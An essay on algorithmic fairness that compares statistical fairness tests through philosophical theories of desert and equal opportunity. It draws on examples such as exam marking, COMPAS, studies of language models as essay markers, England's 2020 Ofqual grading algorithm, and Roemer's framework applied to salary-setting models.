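For the exam, J is what the paper deserves and U is the value of the grade. Loi and colleagues suggest counting an A as 1 and a B as 0.5. With those values, Buddhists who wrote an A paper receive 0.51 on average, and Muslims who wrote one receive almost 1. Among students who wrote a B paper, Buddhists average 0.50 and Muslims 0.99. The marker is therefore unfair, although its grades are equally reliable for both groups.

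The principle allows a good deal of bad luck. If innocent defendants born on odd dates lost their cases more often than those born on even dates, the wrongful convictions would be unjust, but the procedure could still be fair, because nobody's social position depends on their birth date. Satisfying the principle is also necessary for fairness but not sufficient. A teacher who tossed a coin for every grade would satisfy it but give many students grades they did not deserve.

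Equalized odds follows from the principle when the decision is the benefit (U = D) and the true label is the justifier (J = Y). Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume justice requires giving it to all and only the children who would otherwise leave early. Among children who need the cash, the chance of getting it should then be the same for every race, and likewise among children who don't need it.

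This result can seem to give white children help on easier terms. Suppose that 40 of 100 black children and 20 of 100 white children would leave early, and that in each group the city helps three quarters of those who would leave and a tenth of those who would stay. It helps 36 black children, of whom 83 per cent needed the money, and 23 white children, of whom 65 per cent did. Among the children it turns away, 16 per cent of the black children and 6 per cent of the white children will leave. Loi and colleagues accept this apparent disparity as a consequence of their view, arguing that breaking either test has some counterintuitive result.

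Predictive value parity requires the opposite substitutions, with the true label as the benefit (U = Y) and the decision as the justifier (J = D). Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. After watching each client drive for ten hours, the company recommends that the client either race or stay out. The only benefit that counts is surviving the race. They assume, drawing loosely on T. M. Scanlon's account of warnings, that clients told to race have a claim to survive and that those who ignored a warning do not. Fairness then requires that clients with the same recommendation be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

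They admit that they chose this moral theory because it yields the test they wanted to illustrate. It is hard to think of a more ordinary case, since J = D means that the decision itself creates the claim. In an exam, the mark should depend on what the student deserves, not the other way round. A student who receives an A by mistake may be entitled to keep it under the university's rules, but being given the A does not make her deserve it.

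Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, extended the scheme to other tests. If nothing justifies giving one person more than another, it yields demographic parity. If inequality matters only among people with the favourable label, it yields the equal opportunity measure. They give the example of a bank that thinks good borrowers deserve loans and sees no unfairness in how defaulters' undeserved loans are spread. (Loi and Heidari had earlier helped to match the same tests to economists' models of equal opportunity.)

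| Test | Benefit, U | Justifier, J |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The decision | The true label |
| Equal opportunity measure | The decision | The true label, counting only people for whom it is favourable |
| Predictive value parity | The true label | The decision |
| Demographic parity | The decision | None |

The equal opportunity measure would not detect that 100 Muslims but only one Buddhist received an A for a B paper. This omission is important in marking because, if employers rank applicants by their grades, undeserved As harm everyone who earned an A.

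### Whether unequal error rates are unfair at all

The argument over error rates became prominent because of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The program's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both statements were true. The overall rearrest rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, and when the rates differ that much, equally reliable scores will generally produce unequal error rates.

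Long concludes that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. On his view, a fair procedure properly weighs the risk of each kind of mistake for each person and sets its threshold accordingly. If a mistake is equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same threshold. If detention before trial does more damage to black defendants, they may be owed a more lenient threshold because of that damage, not because of their rearrest rate. If the same score means an 80 per cent risk for white defendants and a 60 per cent risk for black defendants, the score is unfair because it in effect applies a harsher threshold to black defendants. Long therefore treats equally reliable scores as necessary for fairness when the thresholds are right, but not as sufficient, since a procedure can also be needlessly inaccurate for everybody.

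His main argument concerns a course with two discussion sections of 30 students. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The marker's Bs are right 80 per cent of the time in both. It gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 should have been As, and 20 Bs in Section 2, of which 4 should have been As. So it gives a B to 10 per cent of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 and to 40 per cent of those in Section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of the 4 in Section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

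Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the marker would have treated him the same there. If a higher error rate gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, nobody can complain of it, so it isn't unfair. Long adds a variation in which the marker is harsher on Section 1 and gives 12 of its papers a B, 3 of them wrongly. Only 15 per cent of Section 1's A papers now get a B, against 40 per cent in Section 2, yet Filbert is still better off in Section 2.

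The argument depends on how the marker came to have these error rates, which Long does not say. Suppose the marker never learns which section a paper comes from, and misjudges one in ten of the A papers and one in ten of the B papers. It would then give an A to 90 per cent of the A papers in each section, but its As would be right 95 per cent of the time in Section 1 and 82 per cent in Section 2. It would therefore satisfy equalized odds and fail predictive value parity. Long's figures require either that Section 2's A papers are harder to recognise, perhaps because more of them are near the borderline, or that the marker takes the section into account. If Filbert's paper was borderline, it would have received a B in either section, and Long is right. If the marker demanded more of papers from the weaker section, Filbert had a very good reason to want to be in the other section.

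(Long's marker isn't equally reliable in every respect, either. Its As are right for 18 of 20 students in Section 1 but only 6 of 10 in Section 2. The 606-paper version repairs this.)

Long also points out that equalizing the error rates would require the teacher to raise some grades in Section 2 or lower some in Section 1, for which there seems to be no reason. Similarly, if officials used COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalizing the false positive rates would mean raising the bar for black defendants or lowering it for white defendants. Long thinks people find the test plausible because they imagine a case without uncertainty. If officials knew which 150 people were fit for a trip with 120 places, an equal lottery would be fair, and giving men worse odds than women would be discrimination. When nobody knows who is fit, officials can equalize those odds only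 by applying different thresholds to men and women who look equally likely to be fit.

Loi and colleagues answer that discussion sections are the wrong kind of group. A procedure can be fair despite unequal error rates between sections, but this does not show that it can be fair despite unequal error rates between religions or races. If courts convicted 30 per cent of innocent black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, they say, this would seem unfair even to someone who knew that race had not caused the difference. They apply the same reasoning to a marker who is worse at judging young students' papers when one religious group is younger than the other. They consider the marker unfair to the younger group as long as the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society.

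This explains why readers react differently to the two examples, but it doesn't refute Long's argument. If a Buddhist student's paper would have got a B whoever wrote it, she has no more reason than Filbert to wish to belong to the other group. Loi and colleagues have to hold that inequality between such groups matters even when no member can complain of different treatment. They acknowledge that they offer no foundational argument for this, only intuitions about cases and the coherence of their scheme. Someone who thinks that unfairness must always be unfairness to a particular person can reasonably reject their view. The marker in Loi and colleagues' own example is an easier case. Its grades follow religion so closely that it very probably uses religion or a proxy for it, and then Long's argument can't be used to defend it.

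Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disputes Long's other claim, that scores must be equally reliable across groups. He argues in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that nobody applies this standard to ordinary hiring, and that algorithms should not be held to a different one. He would sometimes allow scores to be less reliable for one group when the groups' underlying rates differ, but he leaves open the possibility that neither test defines fairness.

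### Group rates and individual chances

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Sune Holm tries to find a single idea of fairness behind the competing tests. He draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital cannot satisfy both. It should still give the kidney to one of them, and it can be partly fair by drawing lots, which gives the patients equal chances.

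Holm reads each statistical test as a demand for equal chances among people with equal claims. The tests differ only in what gives someone a claim. Under equalized odds, it is the actual outcome, such as having written an A paper, and under predictive value parity, it is the prediction. Holm thinks outcomes are the better basis for claims, which favours equal error rates.

Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that equal rates for groups don't give individuals equal chances. Most algorithms are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Once a student has handed in her paper, her chance of getting an A from a deterministic marker is either 0 or 1. A true positive rate of 70 per cent describes her group, and isn't her own chance or perhaps that of anyone in the group.

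Chance in the marking wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that 400 students all wrote A papers, and that the marker gives As as follows:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| White students | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| All students | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 280 of 400 |

The true positive rate is 70 per cent for black students, white students, men and women, but a black woman still has a much worse chance than a black man with an equally good paper. Testing black women, black men, white women and white men separately would reveal this, but there could be further differences within each of those groups.

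The objection works against Holm, because Broome's principle concerns the claims of particular people. It is weaker against fair equality of chances, which compares group averages and guarantees individuals nothing. But desert, like a claim, belongs to an individual. A student who wrote an A paper and got a B has not received what she deserves, even if equally deserving students in other groups are marked down just as often.

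Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, tries to save Holm's idea with a different test. An algorithm treats equal claims fairly if its decision would have been the same had the person's race, or some other feature irrelevant to the claim, been different. Similarly, a draw for a kidney can be fair even if physics settled the result in advance, so long as the losers would still have lost had they been friends of the hospital's staff. Applying this test to an exam comes close to asking whether Filbert should wish he were in Section 1, except that for race or religion the test can be read in two ways. It could ask whether the same paper would have received the same mark with another name on it, or whether the student would have received the same mark had he grown up in another community and written a different paper. Castro's proposal draws on a method that traces how race affects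 an applicant's earlier grades and test scores, so it covers more than the name on the paper.

### Language models as markers

Teachers have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to mark real work. There is no infallible way to check the mark on a real essay, so researchers compare a model's marks with those of human markers. They often report quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when the marks agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. It penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones.

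Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities in March 2026. The best kappa for any model or combination of models was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. Human marks are not a very reliable standard, though. In an earlier study of a British psychology degree, the correlation between two people's marks for the same compulsory work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the unit. The best single model's rank correlation with the human marks was within that range at Cambridge, at 0.67, and just below it at the other two universities.

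All three models pulled marks towards the middle. A ten-mark difference between two assignments shrank to about three. On average, the models marked work that humans had placed below 50 nearly 12 marks too high, and first-class work (70 or above) nearly 12 marks too low. If the human marks are roughly right, the best students lose most and the weakest gain most, so rewards follow merit less closely. Averaging the three models' marks did not fix this, because the models made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

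None of the models marked better when given the university's full marking criteria, and Gemini marked much worse, so Corsi and colleagues left the full criteria out of their main test. Leaving them out is a problem if, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold, people deserve to be judged on the dimensions they had reason to expect. The models' marks also rose with sentence complexity, which had no detectable effect on the human marks. Corsi and colleagues warn that such features of style vary with language background and schooling, though they did not compare groups of students.

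Other studies show similar or somewhat closer agreement. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) found a concordance of 0.81 between GPT-5's marks and a human marker's, where 1 is perfect agreement, though on a small set of questions. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that strong open-weight models agreed with human overall essay scores with a kappa of about 0.6. The models were less dependable on separate traits such as grammar, which they tended to mark too harshly. For students still learning English, *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that language models' scores differed from human scores, but by less overall than an older scoring program's did.

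*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of groups. Gayed used a model already trained on 480 marked essays to score 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Speakers of each of 11 languages had written 1,100 of the essays, and human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model's band matched the human one for 78 per cent of the essays, with a kappa of 0.702. But among essays that humans had rated high, the model also rated 85.6 per cent of those by German speakers high and only 51.6 per cent of those by Japanese speakers, a gap of 34 percentage points in the true positive rate.

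Humans had also rated 61.2 per cent of the German speakers' essays high, but only 17.1 per cent of the Japanese speakers'. Because of this difference, closing the gap by applying the model's overall true and false positive rates to both groups would have left about 93 per cent of its high ratings correct for German speakers, but only about 62 per cent for Japanese speakers. A university that admitted students based on high ratings might then learn to trust those ratings less for Japanese speakers.

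Gayed found that within every band, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on a five-point scale, than essays by speakers of East Asian languages. The mix of languages in the training essays did not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

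Gayed offers two explanations. The German speakers' high-band essays may really have been better, with more near the top of the band, while the Japanese speakers' were closer to the borderline. Or the model may have reacted to habits of sentence structure or organisation that come from a writer's first language and have little to do with the essay's quality. If the essays really differed in quality, Long would see nothing unfair in the unequal rates, but Loi and colleagues could still object if they took the human band as the measure of what an essay deserves. If the model was reacting to first languages, both sides could object. The raters' finer scores would help decide between the explanations, but the public collection of essays includes only the three bands.

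## England's 2020 exam grades, awarded without an exam

In August 2020 English exam boards issued more than 700,000 A-level grades for exams that nobody had sat, so unlike a teacher or language model marking a piece of work, they had no exam answers to read. Students usually take A levels at 18, and universities choose among applicants largely by their grades, which run from A* to E, with U for a fail.

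The government cancelled the exams in March because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, had first advised ministers to hold them with candidates spaced apart, as Tidman (2020) reported in *'Worst-case scenario'*. Ministers instead told Ofqual to find a way to calculate grades and to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

### From a ranking to a grade

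Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method in full. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of their students from best to worst. Of these, the model used only the ranking for most students, because their classes were fairly large. It calculated from the school's past results how many of each grade the class should get, and assigned them in rank order.

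For each grade, the model calculated P, the share of the class that would get that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who reached the grade in that subject over the previous three years. The rest of the formula adjusts for how this year's class compares with earlier ones on GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. The share of this year's students who would reach the grade if they did as well as students nationally with similar GCSE results is q, and p is the same figure for the school's past students. The factor r is the share of this year's students with GCSE records or the share of past students with them, whichever is lower, so missing records reduce the adjustment.

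In Ofqual's own example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past students got an A*. This year's class is slightly stronger, with q at 6.5 per cent and p at 5.2, and r is 0.89. P is therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × 1.3 = 7.9 per cent. In a class of 35 that is 2.8 students, so the top three get an A*. Finally, the boards placed all students on one national scale and could move the grade boundaries to bring national results into line with a national prediction.

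Percentages mean little in a class of four, so small classes had a separate rule. If n students entered this year and m in the past years combined, Ofqual measured the size of the class as

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

When H was above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade the class received. When H was below 5, the exam boards used the teachers' grades. In between, they blended the two, giving the teachers' grades more weight the smaller H was.

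### The best student in an ordinary school

Suppose Hana is the best of 20 mathematics students at her school, and her teachers predict an A*. None of the 60 students who took the subject there in the previous three years got an A*. All of these students, past and present, have GCSE records, and this year's class has the same spread of GCSE results as the earlier ones, so q equals p and P equals c.

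| Grade | Past students | Teachers' grades | Model's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 |

There is no A* to give out, so Hana gets an A. Six of her classmates also drop a grade.

Even very good GCSE results might not have helped Hana. In an illustrative table from Ofqual, 36.1 per cent of students in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A* in the subject, against 2.8 per cent of those in the third tenth. Suppose Hana is in the top tenth and her class of 20 is otherwise just like past ones, which had a student from the third tenth in her place. That raises q by (36.1 − 2.8)/20, or about 1.7 percentage points. In a class of 20, this is a third of a student, which the model rounds to zero. A large enough fall in the national A* boundary could still get her an A*, but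 that would depend on results across the country.

If Hana's school had entered 3 students this year and 9 in the past, H would have been 4.5, and she would have kept her A* for the same work.

### Whose grades fell

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, nearly all by one grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. About two thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. Even so, the share of grades at A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, because the teachers had predicted a far larger rise.

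The figures by type of school come from Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The last column gives the final grades students received after Ofqual withdrew the model's grades.

| Type of school | Teachers' grades lowered | A or above, 2019 | A or above, model | A or above, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Selective state school | 39.1% | 36.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
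| Comprehensive | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form college | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education college | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Small classes explain much of the independent schools' advantage. About 8 per cent of their entries were in classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual had foreseen that exempting small classes would produce more high grades. It decided not to offset them by lowering grades in large classes, which would have penalised students there for other teachers' generosity.

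Social background made less difference than the school figures might suggest. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into three groups by the level of income deprivation where they live. Compared with the teachers' grades, the model cut the share of students at grade C or above by 10.4 percentage points in the most deprived group and 8.3 in the least deprived. At A or above, it cut the most deprived group's share by 10.4 points and the least deprived group's by 11.4. The charge that the model marked down poorer students more heavily is therefore true around grade C but not at the top grades. In 2019 the gap between the two groups at grade C or above was 7.7 points. The teachers' grades would have narrowed it to 4.3, and the model widened it to 6.4. This widening counts against the model only if the teachers were right, and Ofqual cites research in which teachers overestimate disadvantaged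 students more than others.

### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Ofqual thought it would be unfair to award the teachers' grades unadjusted. The share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year, and students from 2019 and 2021 would have had to compete against inflated results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted what students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a student with strict teachers would have lost out to an equally good student with lenient ones.

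Past research also gave Ofqual a reason to trust the rankings. Teachers had predicted about half of grades correctly, a third too high and a sixth too low. But recent studies found a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85 between predicted and actual grades, so teachers were fairly good at ranking students even when they misjudged the grade.

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, its grades were within one grade of the real ones for over 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But Ofqual assumed in the test that each school's ranking was correct, and nobody could assume that about the rankings teachers supplied in 2020. "Within one grade" is also a generous standard, since it counts the model's grade for Hana as accurate even though a university place can depend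 on one grade.

### The withdrawal and the grades that followed

Students received their results on 13 August. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had promised that they could appeal using their mock exam results, but Ofqual published guidance on this and withdrew it on 15 August, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Two days later Ofqual's chair announced that every student would get the teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) cited the anguish the results had caused, the damage to public confidence and the burden of appeals on schools. Williamson (2020) said there was more inconsistency and unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

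In September Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that the fundamental mistake was to believe the public would ever accept such a system. He added in writing that a "better" algorithm would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable, as reported in Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair*. If he was right, the problem was the kind of evidence the model used.

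The final grade was the teachers' grade in 97.8 per cent of cases. Ofqual later calculated that the share of grades at A or above had risen by 12.9 percentage points since 2019, with rises of 22 points in music and 9 in mathematics. Of the types of school and college in the table, independent schools gained most at A or above, and their lead over sixth-form colleges grew from 21 points in 2019 to 29. Further education colleges gained more at C or above, where their share of grades rose from 64 to 80 per cent.

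Nobody can say how many of these grades were too high, because there is no exam to check them against. Ofqual found no evidence that either the model's grades or the final ones were systematically biased against disadvantaged students. But it was examining whether the 2020 process had introduced bias, and a process that introduces no bias can still leave existing inequalities unchanged.

### What the students had earned

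In July 2020 the same committee of MPs had titled its report on the calculated grades *Getting the grades they've earned*. Sherwood (2020), in *The exams catastrophe*, remarks on the irony of the title. If students earn a grade by performing in an exam, nobody had earned these grades. The model was meant to predict the grade a student would most likely have achieved, and under the temporality principle a performance that never took place can't make anyone deserving.

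Past coursework looks like a better desert base, because students had already done it themselves. But it counted towards the grade in only some subjects, many students may have finished only part of it, and the exam boards had not checked the schools' marking. Recent reforms had also moved formal assessment to the end of the course, so there were no earlier module results to use. Mock exams and homework were still available, but schools set and marked them in their own ways.

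Desert also supports an objection. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan hold that people deserve to be judged on the dimensions they had reason to expect. If so, a student who treated a February mock as practice and saved her revision for Easter has a complaint when the mock settles her grade. Her complaint is stronger if a grade is like a prize for one performance than if it rewards knowledge and skill, with the exam serving only as evidence of them. On the second view, Hana could deserve an A* without sitting any exam, and her coursework is further, though imperfect, evidence of her own knowledge and skill.

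The model does badly on either view. Hana's rank is at least partly a fact about her, but the aboutness principle excludes the number of A* grades at her school between 2017 and 2019, because those grades belong to other people. Ofqual arranged real exams in the autumn, which would have supplied the missing performance, but most university courses had begun by then.

### A school's record as a qualification

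Formal equality of opportunity requires that places go to applicants on the basis of relevant qualifications, and a university that selects by grades assumes that they measure what each applicant knows. In 2020 the model's grades also depended on what earlier students at the same school had achieved. A defender could say that a school's past results are relevant because they predict later results well. When Ofqual looked at GCSE results for 2015 and 2016, 90 per cent of schools were stable, and only 0.8 per cent had improved by more than the national average change in both years. Ofqual therefore made no allowance for schools that seemed to be improving.

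Evidence that someone is qualified is different from a qualification. Knowing calculus helps a person study physics, but having attended a school with good results doesn't unless she learned calculus there, in which case the calculus should count rather than the school. A credit score has a better claim to relevance than a school's results because it rests partly on the borrower's own payments.

Ofqual nearly conceded this when it discussed private candidates, who enter through a school that may never have taught them. It called the case for applying the school's history to them "questionable", because the school's teaching would have had little or no effect on their performance. This implies that, for everyone else, the history was a proxy for the effects of teaching. Poor teaching does leave some students knowing less, and whether they should be disadvantaged by it is a question of fair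 equality of opportunity. But Hana learned the mathematics anyway, and the model graded her as if she had not, which is wrong even on the formal view. The same pattern would also violate fair equality of chances if it disadvantaged equally able students from one social group.

### Judging people by others like them

Hana's complaint rules out too much if we generalize it to say that institutions should judge people on their own conduct and not on the conduct of similar people. Suppose her teacher predicts an A* because she scored 88 in a mock. The score supports that prediction only because earlier students with similar scores went on to do well. A bank that treats missed payments as a warning also relies on what other borrowers did next. Grading a real exam also means generalizing, from a few hours of answers to everything the student is supposed to know. If every prediction about a person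 draws on other cases, we need a further reason to object to the model.

One could object instead that the model was too coarse. It did not use Hana's GCSE results individually and, in a class of her size, did not use her predicted grade at all, though both might have distinguished her from earlier students. Ofqual had an answer to this complaint about accuracy, which was that using predicted grades would have rewarded schools that predicted generously. If school records turned out to predict better than teachers do, the complaint would disappear, but Hana would presumably still object.

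Her objection is more convincing if it is about how much her own conduct could affect her grade. Other students' results help to interpret her mock score, but she produced that score and could have produced a different one. She had no influence on how students at her school did in 2017. Once she was top of the class, further work could not raise her grade. A student lower down could gain by overtaking a classmate, but the classmate might then drop a grade, because the school's past results largely determined how many of each grade it would get. In an ordinary year the exam boards also steer national results towards a prediction, but no school has a quota, and one student's excellent paper has almost no effect on anyone else's grade.

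The day before the results came out, Ofqual defended the grades in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020), saying that every grade was based on teachers' judgements, either alone or combined with statistics. Hana's grade did depend on her teachers' judgement that she was the best in her class, but their judgement of how good she was had no effect on it.

This narrower objection applies to rewards much more than to forecasts. A university wrongs no one by using the records of its new students' schools to estimate how many of them will need extra mathematics teaching. Ofqual's first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. Its method was reasonable as a way to forecast those grades, but students and universities also use grades as rewards.

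Exam grades can also be wrong, but the model's mistakes were worse for at least two reasons. Anyone who knew the formula could predict that it would grade strong students too low if they were in large classes at schools with weak records. Students who doubt an exam mark can also ask for their paper to be marked again, but Hana had no paper to re-mark.

The teachers' grades answer her objection, since better work could have raised her predicted grade without lowering a classmate's. But equally good students got different grades if one school's teachers were more generous than another's. Someone who prefers the teachers' grades must think it worse to grade a student by her predecessors' results than by her own teachers' leniency. That is reasonable if grades are a reward, because the teachers had at least seen her work.

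## Setting pay by effort relative to circumstances

Ofqual converted Hana's class rank into a grade using the results of earlier students at her school. The economist John Roemer would keep the rank and ignore the school's record. On his theory of equal opportunity, if school is the only relevant difference in their circumstances, the best of 20 students at a weak school has tried as hard as the best of 20 at a strong one, and the two should end up equally well off.

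Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, applied this theory to classifiers. In their running example, a business owner sets salaries using a model trained on past records to predict what salary would improve each employee's performance. That salary is the true label, but it may not be what the employee deserves. For example, someone with long experience could get a low label because they would work just as hard for less money.

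### Types and ranks

In Roemer's theory, people compete for something, such as income, and how much they get depends on their circumstances, their effort and the policy in force. A type is a set of people with nearly the same circumstances. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, imagines sorting about a million people by sex, race, and rural or urban background, with two values each, and by IQ and parents' income, with four values each. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types of about 8,000 people each.

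Incomes still vary within a type, and Roemer attributes that variation to effort. He does not need to observe effort, because if more effort always brings more income to people of the same type, then a person at the 60th percentile of their type for income is also at its 60th percentile for effort. As *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out, this avoids having to split each person's qualifications into a part due to effort and a part due to circumstances.

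Roemer compares people's ranks within their types because circumstances also affect how hard people try. In *Equality of opportunity: A progress report* (2002), he supposes that effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. An effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. People don't choose the range of effort in their type, so Roemer thinks they shouldn't gain or lose by it. A white man from an advantaged family and a black woman from a disadvantaged one have tried equally hard if both are at the 60th centile of their types, even if he studied for many more hours. Roemer adds that this makes sense only if we can explain how her circumstances made studying harder.

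Heidari and colleagues set out two formal conditions. Let c be a person's circumstances, e their effort and φ the policy, which here is the rule for setting salaries. F^φ(x | c, e) is the share of people with circumstances c and effort e who receive x or less. The Rawlsian condition is

F^φ(x | c, e) = F^φ(x | c′, e)

for every amount x, every level of effort e and every pair of circumstances c and c′. The luck egalitarian condition replaces the level of effort with π, a person's rank within their type, from 0 to 1:

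F^φ(x | c, π) = F^φ(x | c′, π)

Both conditions require the whole distribution of salaries to match, not just the average. "Effort" here means everything society holds people responsible for, so in the Rawlsian version it includes natural talent. That version also assumes that circumstances have not affected anyone's effort.

### Alice, Bob, Anna and Ben

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Suppose a firm employs all four and pays each £20,000 plus £2,000 for each year of education. The last column shows what the firm could pay them by rank without changing the total.

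| | Years of education | Rank within gender | Pay by years | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 7 | 1st | £34,000 | £32,000 |
| Alice | 5 | 1st | £30,000 | £32,000 |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd | £30,000 | £28,000 |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd | £26,000 | £28,000 |

Paying by years of education satisfies the Rawlsian condition, because Alice and Bob have the same education and the same salary. It fails the luck egalitarian condition, because Ben earns £4,000 more than Alice although each ranks first. Paying by rank removes that gap and lowers Bob's salary by £2,000. The Rawlsian condition compares Bob with Alice, who has the same education, while the luck egalitarian condition compares him with Anna, who also came second.

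Whether Bob has a complaint depends on why the women have less education. If families and schools discouraged them, Alice overcame an obstacle that Bob never faced, and her five years may well show more effort than his. If there was no such obstacle, Bob has lost money because another man studied longer.

Neither condition determines how much more the higher rank should earn. Salaries of £59,000 for first place and £1,000 for second would also satisfy the luck egalitarian condition. In *Equality of Opportunity* (2013), Roemer and Trannoy say desert is fundamental to the theory, since people deserve more the harder they try. But they admit they have no theory of how much reward a given effort deserves.

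The firm could also make pay equal at each rank by cutting the men's salaries to the women's. Roemer's rule for choosing a policy gives it no credit for that. If v_c(π, φ) is what people of type c at rank π receive under policy φ, the best policy is the one that maximizes

∫₀¹ min_c v_c(π, φ) dπ

The measure is the average, over all ranks, of the worse-paid type's salary at each rank. When the firm pays by years, the lower salaries are £30,000 and £26,000, an average of £28,000. Paying by rank raises the average to £30,000. Cutting Ben's pay to £30,000 and Bob's to £26,000 instead leaves the average at £28,000.

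### From effort to tests of fairness

To apply these conditions to a model that makes mistakes, Heidari and colleagues distinguish a person's actual utility, a, from their effort-based utility, d. The second is what the person should receive given only the things they are accountable for, such as education and experience. The advantage the model gives someone is

u = a − d

An employee who should earn £32,000 and gets £30,000 has an advantage of −£2,000. If a model set everyone's pay at exactly what they should earn, everyone's advantage would be zero. Real models make mistakes, and fairness requires that people with the same d have the same chances of gaining or losing from those mistakes, whatever their circumstances.

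Suppose the firm pays either a high salary (1) or a low one (0). Let Ŷ be the salary the model chooses and Y the true label. Setting a = Ŷ and d = Y yields equalized odds. Fair equality of chances similarly yielded equalized odds when the decision was the benefit and the true label was the justifier. For example, among employees whose label is 1, u is 0 for those who get the high salary and −1 for those who don't. If u has the same distribution among these men and women, their true positive rates are equal.

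Other choices of a and d produce other tests:

| Test | Actual utility, a | Effort-based utility, d | Version | Moral assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The decision | The same for everyone | Rawlsian | Everyone deserves the same salary |
| Equalized odds | The decision | The true label | Rawlsian | Everyone with the same label deserves the same salary |
| Equal accuracy | The squared error | The same for everyone | Rawlsian | Being overpaid and being underpaid count alike |
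| Predictive value parity | The true label | The decision | Luck egalitarian | The prediction shows what people deserve, and the label is what benefits them |

The assumption behind equalized odds fails if the labels reflect past injustice. Women who have learned to expect low pay might work just as well for less. The model would then learn to pay them less, and a firm could satisfy equalized odds while underpaying them all.

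Predictive value parity has the strangest assumptions, but Heidari and colleagues find a fairly ordinary case that fits them. Students on an online course take a hard oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to try again. Students see a model's prediction of whether they are likely to pass, based on how they have studied. The prediction has no value in itself, but passing does. Students are also arguably responsible for how they studied, so those with the same prediction should be equally likely to pass, whatever their race. Their claim rests on their study habits, and the prediction stands in for those habits only if the model measures them equally well in every group.

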